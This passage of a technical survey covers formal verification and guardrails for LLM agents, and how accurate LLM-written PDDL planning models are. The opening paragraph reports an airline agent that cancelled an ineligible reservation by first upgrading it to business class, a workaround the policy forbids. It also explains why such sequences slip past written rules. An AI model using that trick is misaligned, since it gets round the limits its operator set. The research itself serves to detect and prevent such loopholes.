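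A fuller model is useful when no single call reveals the problem. In one of He and colleagues' unguarded runs, a customer wanted to cancel a reservation that did not qualify. The policy allows cancellation of business-class tickets, so the agent upgraded the reservation to business class and then cancelled it. He and colleagues call this a workaround that the policy does not permit, but an agent could upgrade the reservation, look it up again, run the flown check and cancel without breaking any of their 24 published rules. With an action model of the tools, an engineer could make "an ineligible reservation is cancelled" the goal and let a planner search for a way to reach it. The planner would find the upgrade sequence before any customer thought of it. SOTERIA verifies the plan for the task at hand and does not search for sequences that defeat the policy.

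Looking ahead also prevents dead ends, such as when the robot enters the Aisle with too little charge to leave. If a customer wants to change flights, for example, an agent might cancel the old booking before finding out that the new flight is full. The rules permit each call, but the customer is left without a seat.

Duties that arise after an action, such as reading a file back, require a monitor that tracks the whole run. Such rules seem to be rare in written policies. Hong and colleagues found that five of 93 requirements needed more than simple checks, and only two of SOTERIA's 98 rules concern a later duty. A developer should therefore start by putting checks inside the tools, and then build an action model to search for remaining loopholes and dead ends. The proportion of such rules may differ in domains without a written policy, which these studies could not examine.

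### Rules that a model writes as it goes

A household has no written policy to take rules from, and whether an action is dangerous often depends on what is in the room. For example, switching on a microwave is harmless unless there is a fork inside. *RoboSafe* (2025) describes a guardrail in which a vision-language model, which reads both images and text, writes the rules as Python code during the task, and an ordinary Python interpreter runs them.

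Before each action, the guardrail lists the visible objects and their properties, retrieves three similar cases from its memory, and writes conditions such as "the robot is not holding a knife, fork or hammer". If the robot breaks one, the guardrail blocks the action. It also derives rules about order from the instruction at the start of the task:

- **Prerequisite:** take the fork out before switching on the microwave.
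- **Obligation:** turn the stove off within two steps of turning it on.
- **Adjacency:** one action must come immediately after another.

When the robot is about to break one of these duties, the guardrail adds the missing action to the plan. It can therefore enforce duties that a monitor could not enforce just by blocking actions, as we would expect from Ligatti and colleagues' theory of monitors.

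The experiments used three kinds of household agent, all based on GPT-4o, in a simulator. The table shows averages over the three.

| Guardrail | Hazardous instructions carried out | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 96% |
| ThinkSafe, a model that judges each action | 8% | 24% |
| AgentSpec, with rules written by people | 66% | 91% |
| RoboSafe | 5% | 89% |

ThinkSafe was nearly as good as RoboSafe at stopping hazards, but it also blocked most ordinary work. AgentSpec's fixed rules rarely interfered with ordinary work but missed most hazards. On longer tasks with rules about the order of steps, agents with RoboSafe made and carried out a safe plan 32% of the time, compared with 8% without a guardrail.

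RoboSafe does not provide the guarantee that a fixed rule does. The interpreter applies each condition exactly, but the vision-language model may overlook the fork or write the wrong condition. The guardrail's eight starting examples came from the same benchmark as the test tasks, so it may do worse in a kitchen with different hazards.

### Training a model to obey the constraints

A developer can also try to train the model so that it seldom proposes a forbidden plan. Fan and colleagues began by training SafeGen-LLM on plans that obey PDDL3 constraints. They then used reinforcement learning, with the standard validator VAL as the source of rewards. The model writes several plans for a problem, and the training program ranks them in this order, from worst to best:

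1. The plan has the wrong format.
2. It breaks a safety constraint.
3. It contains an action whose preconditions don't hold.
4. It is safe but does not reach the goal.
5. It is safe and reaches the goal.

A plan that fails late scores higher than one that fails early in the same way. The program measures how far a plan gets relative to the length of a known solution, so the model can't improve its score by writing a shorter plan.

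Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models trained on all four domains, solved at most 2% of the test problems in any domain before training. After training on example plans it solved 70% to 100%, and after reinforcement learning it solved 88% to 100%. It broke a safety constraint in one of 200 problems. When Fan and colleagues described the problems in ordinary English instead of PDDL, it broke constraints in 4% of them.

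These are good results for a small model, but they are not a guarantee. The test had 50 problems per domain, and no violations in 50 problems is compatible with a true violation rate of almost 6%. The test problems also came from the four domains used in training, so the results do not show whether the model would obey a new kind of constraint.

Fan and colleagues also used a verifier to check each plan, and the model generated another if the verifier found an error. This raised the trained model's success rate from 95.5% to 97.5%, with an average of 1.16 attempts. With the same verifier, the untrained model reached only 25% and averaged more than four attempts. The trained model needed fewer attempts because it produced valid plans more often.

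### How plan length limits verification

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) survey 38 studies and estimate that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. Software-engineering tasks can take over 100 actions, and an autonomous research assistant may need over 500. The survey attributes the limit to exponential growth in the number of states as plans get longer.

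This is more a description of the systems researchers have tested than a limit of the mathematics. The number of states in an action model depends on the number of facts. The warehouse with the gate has ten reachable states however long the robot works, and its certificate covers runs of any length. A verifier also needs to consider only the tool calls that a language model produces, whereas the survey counts about 100,000 possible continuations at each step, one for every token in the model's vocabulary. The growing number of states is still a problem for open-ended jobs, in which each new file or message can add facts to the action model.

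Length matters much less for other kinds of check. A validator goes through a single plan once, so its work grows roughly in proportion to the number of actions. AgentSpec takes a few milliseconds per rule. AgentProof checks workflow graphs with up to 5,000 nodes in under a second, but only if a developer has fixed the whole workflow in advance. Most agents choose each step after seeing the result of the last one, and no method in the survey gives complete guarantees for such agents.

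SOTERIA appeared after the survey's systematic search ended in May 2026. It avoids long proofs by keeping plans short. With sub-plans, half of its airline plans had eight steps or fewer, and each covered the conversation only until the customer's next message. On Toolathlon, where runs could last 100 steps, the models tested with SOTERIA completed at most 30% of tasks without guardrails, so SOTERIA's low scores there don't show that verification failed because of length.

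Dantas and colleagues propose verifying only the dangerous parts of a long job, such as logging in, deleting files or moving money, on the assumption that the steps in between are safe. None of the studies they reviewed has a way to identify those parts automatically, so an engineer would have to mark them by hand. Any action left unmarked would not be verified.

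## How accurate are the models and rules that people and language models write?

A verifier applies only the conditions written in the model. If the warehouse model omits one, the search, the certificate and the monitor all rely on a wrong model, even though they work correctly. Researchers have measured how often language models make such mistakes, usually by giving them a description in English and checking the PDDL they write.

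### Four standards for a written model

Suppose the description states that people come and go, and that the robot may enter the Aisle only when nobody is there. The author gets everything right except the move from the Dock:

```
(:action enter-aisle-from-dock
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (at-dock)
  :effect (and (at-aisle) (not (at-dock))))
```

The condition `(not (people-in-aisle))` is missing. Whether anyone notices depends on the standard they apply.

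| Standard | Does this model meet it? |
|---|---|
| The text parses | Yes, it is valid PDDL |
| A plan exists | Yes, the robot can still fetch its load |
| The model means what its author intended | No, the robot may drive from the Dock into a crowd |
| The model matches the world | The text can't settle this; someone has to inspect the warehouse |

The missing precondition makes the model allow the action in too many situations. In a model that enforces a limit, this is the most dangerous mistake, because a planner or monitor that uses the model will allow the move that the limit forbids. In a model of what the robot can physically do, a missing precondition only causes false alarms. An invented precondition is more dangerous there because it makes the search miss accidents, as the leftover conditions did in models learned from recordings.

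### Planetarium and its successors

In 2024, language models usually wrote planning files that parsed and were solvable but described the wrong problem. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) pairs 145,918 English descriptions with correct PDDL and tests language models on part of the set. Of GPT-4o's files, 96.1% parsed and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% described the right problem. A planner would therefore solve the wrong problem for nearly three quarters of the solvable files.

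A program checks whether a file is right by comparing it with the reference. Two files can describe the same problem differently. In a world with two blocks, for example, the goal "A is on B" implies that B is on the table, so a file that also lists this fact has the same goal. The program turns each file into a graph of objects and facts, adds the implied goal facts, and looks for a one-to-one matching of objects that makes the two graphs identical. Zuo and colleagues proved that this test gives the right answer. It takes about 12 milliseconds, but each domain needs its own efficient method for adding the implied facts, and they worked out methods for three domains.

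The 24.8% figure somewhat understates GPT-4o's understanding. Many errors came from GPT-4o adding object types that the supplied domain didn't use, probably because other versions of the same domains do use them. Accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored types.

*An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in Off-the-Shelf LLMs* (Vyas, Graux and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 13,203 of the pairs, and the best matched the reference about 32% of the time. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 60 Planetarium problems, and two of them did much better. GPT-5.5's files were equivalent to the reference in 93.2% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7's in all of them, compared with 26.7% for GPT-4.1-mini. The models could correct each file twice, but the two stronger ones already scored at least 93%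 on the first attempt. With only 60 problems, a model that made no errors could still have a true error rate of almost 5%.

Planetarium is an easy test of how accurately language models write planning models, because it supplies the action model. The language model writes only the objects, the starting state and the goal, so it can't omit an action's preconditions. Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, also warn that language models may be overfitted to Planetarium's three well-known domains.

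A mistake in the starting state can make a safety check give the wrong answer. Suppose people in a warehouse never move and no rule restricts where the robot can go. If the author omits "people in the Aisle" from the starting state, PDDL treats the fact as false, and the search wrongly reports that the robot can never be among people. Parsing the file and finding a delivery plan would not reveal the error, since both still succeed.

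Accuracy also seems to be lower for rules. In the SENTINEL tests, the same two models that did well on Planetarium mistranslated about a quarter of the safety rules. The tasks differ in several ways, but the results suggest that a model that writes good problem files won't necessarily write good rules.

Numbers and durations make it harder even to measure accuracy. Rosa and colleagues also tested problems with fuel levels, timed actions and quantities to minimise. Their automatic checks accepted 98% of GPT-5.5's files, but only 7% matched the reference. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 93% and 25%. A matching file can use different names for objects but must otherwise contain the same facts and minimise the same quantity, so the comparison rejects some equivalent files that are written differently. Each model's true accuracy could be almost anywhere between its two figures.

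### Systems that revise until a planner succeeds

Writing the actions themselves is harder. Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, describe a system called LLM-DMGR that does this from short English descriptions, with the names and parameters of the actions supplied. It first extracts relations such as "robot, at, room" from the text and looks up the words in two dictionaries of meanings. It then works in a loop:

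1. A language model writes one action at a time. A program checks its syntax, another language-model call looks for inconsistencies, and the author gets up to three attempts.
2. Two planners try to solve one sample problem with the assembled model. If either finds a plan, the loop ends.
3. Otherwise language-model agents debate what went wrong, and the author rewrites the model. The whole loop runs at most three times.

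Liu and colleagues tested the finished models on ten new problems in each of ten domains. Planners found plans for 95% of the problems when DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the models and 93% when GPT-5-mini did. In Barman, the hardest domain, they found plans for only 47% and 33%, respectively.

This measure tests only the second standard. Removing a precondition never invalidates a plan, so an over-permissive model can score higher than a correct one. Liu and colleagues therefore also counted how many of the reference's preconditions and effects appeared in the new models, and two of them checked the matches by hand. On average, the new models included 98% or 99% of the preconditions and 97% of the effects. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the model for Miconic, a domain about lifts, planners solved every test problem even though 7% of the reference's preconditions were missing. Some of those preconditions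 may have been redundant, but the planners' success rate did not reveal that any were missing.

High success rates may not depend on the action model. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), agents that wrote PDDL solved every problem in three of four test sets with GPT-5.4. With Gemini 3 Flash, they solved about 97% of problems, but so did the same language model planning without PDDL.

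Stopping when a plan exists causes a worse problem when the correct model has no plan. In the first version of the warehouse rule, for example, people never left the Aisle and the delivery was impossible. LLM-DMGR would treat the missing plan as a fault and trigger a revision, and the easiest revision that produces a plan is to drop the rule. Anyone who uses such a loop to write operating limits needs a way to specify that "no plan" can be the right answer.

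Revision can also make a file less accurate in ordinary tasks. On 60 problems from three other domains, Rosa and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini's corrections raised the share of files that passed their checks from 40% to 42%, but lowered the share that matched the reference from 67% to 57%.

### Trying the plan somewhere else

*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) adds a check on whether the plan makes sense. A language-model agent writes both the action model and the problem, and decides when to edit a file, check its syntax or run a planner, for up to 50 steps. It can also send the plan to a second language-model call, which reads the English description but not the PDDL and looks for steps that the description rules out.

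PDDLCoder, an agent that writes PDDL, solved 95 of 106 problems (89.6%) with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. An evaluator tested one plan per problem in a separate simulated environment that the agent could not use while writing. Nine plans failed, and two problems had no plan. The same language model solved 74.5% of the problems when asked to plan directly, without PDDL. Letting the agent choose its next tool seems to help, since a version that used the same tools in a fixed order solved only 60 problems, but each version ran only once.

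In one test domain, a robot arm moves coloured rings between pegs. The planning models often omitted the precondition that a ring must have nothing on top of it before the arm can move it. PDDLCoder solved 40% of these problems without the second language-model call and 93% with it, because that call detected impossible moves and the agent could then correct them.

This test catches a mistake only if the plan depends on it. Suppose we use the faulty model from the start of this section, and the warehouse robot starts at the Dock, unloaded, with people in the Aisle. The people have to leave because the move from the Store still has its precondition. They can leave before the robot sets off or at any of three later points, so there are four shortest plans, each with six steps. In the three plans where they leave later, the robot enters the Aisle while people are there. If the planner happens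 to return the plan where they leave first, the test passes and nobody learns that the other move is missing its precondition.

### Which tests catch which mistakes

Oswald and colleagues use more than one plan and compare the models in both directions. Let P be a sample of plans from the reference model and P′ a sample from the new one. Let V and V′ be all the valid plans in the reference and the new model. The score is

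½ ( |P ∩ V′| / |P| + |P′ ∩ V| / |P′| )

The first fraction is the share of the reference's plans that work in the new model, and the second is the share of the new model's plans that work in the reference. With the shortest plans in the warehouse example, the shares are 100% and 25%, which gives a score of 62.5%. An evaluator should look at the two shares separately, because a high first share with a low second one suggests that the new model is too permissive, and the reverse suggests that it is too strict.

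The choice of test problems matters as much as the formula. If the Aisle is empty in every problem and nobody moves, both shares are 100%, so the faulty model gets a perfect score.

As feedback, Oswald and colleagues also show the language model plans that work in the reference model but fail in the one it wrote. These plans can reveal a precondition that was wrongly added, but never one that is missing. With GPT-5-mini, their search over different kinds of feedback produced a correct planning model at least once for every domain they tried. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often the search fails.

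| Test | Missing precondition | Invented precondition |
|---|---|---|
| The file parses | Missed | Missed |
| A planner finds a plan | Missed | Caught only if it blocks every plan |
| A plan from the model works in the true environment | Caught if that plan breaks the missing condition | Caught only if it blocks every plan |
| Plans that should work do work | Missed | Caught if one of them breaks the invented condition |
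| Plans that should fail do fail | Caught if one of them breaks the missing condition | Usually missed |
| All the reference's preconditions appear | Caught | Missed |
| The model is equivalent to the reference | Caught | Caught |

Checking whether a model is equivalent to a reference model is the strongest test, but an author who already has a correct reference doesn't need another model. If the reference contains a mistake, a model with the same mistake will pass. Planetarium's program compares only problem files, and neither PDDLCoder nor LLM-DMGR tested its action models for equivalence.

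Plans that should fail are more practical for an operating limit, because people can write them from a list of accidents. In the warehouse, four one-step plans are enough to test the rule on entering. In each, the robot tries to enter an occupied Aisle, either from the Dock or from the Store, and either loaded or unloaded. If the model rejects all four, no plan it accepts can include the robot entering an occupied Aisle. A larger model has too many cases to list, but a planner can search it for a sequence of actions that reaches the forbidden state, and a person can then judge whether that sequence should have been possible.

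The remaining check is to read the model and compare it with the description. Language models can do this, but not always well. Rosa and colleagues checked by hand 24 verdicts from the language-model critic in their own system, and 13 were right. The critic accepted 3 of the 7 files that misrepresented the task and rejected 8 of the 17 that were faithful. The sample is small and a stronger critic would probably do better, but a critic needs testing before anyone relies on its approval.

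### Repairing a faulty model

A program can repair an existing model instead of writing a new one. The user supplies plans that should work and plans that should fail, and specifies the step at which each failure should occur. The program then adds or removes preconditions and effects until every plan works or fails as specified.

A repair can pass all the tests and still be wrong. Suppose there are two tests: a plan that should work, in which the robot leaves the Dock unloaded and makes an ordinary delivery through an empty Aisle, and a plan that should fail, in which a loaded robot drives from the Dock into a crowd in the Aisle. Adding the condition "no people in the Aisle" to the move satisfies both tests, but so does adding "not loaded", which would still let an unloaded robot drive into the crowd. Because each repair is a single change, a purely symbolic program has no basis for choosing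 the right one. A language model can use the names of the facts to guess what the author meant.

*LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, 2026) compared the two approaches on 12 planning domains in which other researchers had randomly added or removed preconditions and effects. Each language model proposed its changes once, without feedback. The F₁ score in the table combines the share of proposed changes that were right with the share of errors that the method found.

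| Method | F₁ | Test plans that behave as required |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic program | 0.49 | 100% |
| GLM 5.2, without seeing the test plans | 0.87 | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with the test plans | 0.82 | 92% |

The language models' repairs came much closer to the original planning models but did not satisfy all the tests. In the Thoughtful domain, both language models' repairs satisfied only 6% of the tests. The domains are public, so the language models may have reproduced some of the correct versions from their training data.

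The symbolic program guarantees a repair that passes every test, but finding the smallest one can take a long time. The program lists the changes that could fix each failed test, then looks for the smallest set of changes that fixes all the failures. This is a form of the hitting-set problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Checking a proposed repair is much easier, because a program only has to run the test plans. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher therefore suggest letting a language model rank the possible changes while a symbolic program makes sure the tests pass, but they have not yet built this.

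### Generating the model from engineering documents

A factory may already have a detailed computer model of its machines, often in SysML, a standard notation for describing a system's parts and how they behave. *Bridging Engineering and AI Planning through Model-Based Knowledge Transformation* (Nabizada, Beers and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to generate PDDL from such models. An engineer picks out the relevant part of the SysML model, labels its elements as types, facts or actions, and adds the product's data, such as the position of each part. A program then writes the PDDL files from templates. The program reports missing definitions, and separate rules catch mistakes such as two types with the same name.

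The method was tried on a robot that screws threaded collars onto rivets inside an aircraft fuselage. The generated model had 12 actions, the validator VAL reported no errors, and a planner found a plan that grouped the work by tool to avoid unnecessary tool changes.

The action for moving to the next rivet is nevertheless over-permissive as published. It requires that the collar at the old rivet is finished and the power is on, but not that the robot is at the old rivet. Suppose the robot has finished rivets 1 and 2 and is at rivet 2. The model allows it to "move from rivet 1 to rivet 3" and counts only the distance between those two. A planner that minimises travel can therefore pick the shortest distance from any finished rivet, so the robot's real route may be longer than planned. VAL reported no errors because the files are valid PDDL and the plan follows from them.

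The method removes one source of mistakes, since nobody has to copy the part names into a separate planning file, and the engineers can regenerate the files when the design changes. But a person still decides what each action requires, and Nabizada and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on how complete and precise the labels are.

Nabizada and colleagues also describe writing PDDL by hand as error-prone. They give no error rate, and none of the other studies discussed here measured one for people, but there are many individual examples of errors. Incorrect models were the most common cause of anomalies on Earth Observing-1 even though experts had reviewed its constraints, and SOTERIA's developers had to correct some of their rules after people compared them with the policies clause by clause. Without a test that gives engineers and language models the same descriptions, we can't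 tell which would more often make errors such as leaving out the people in the Aisle.
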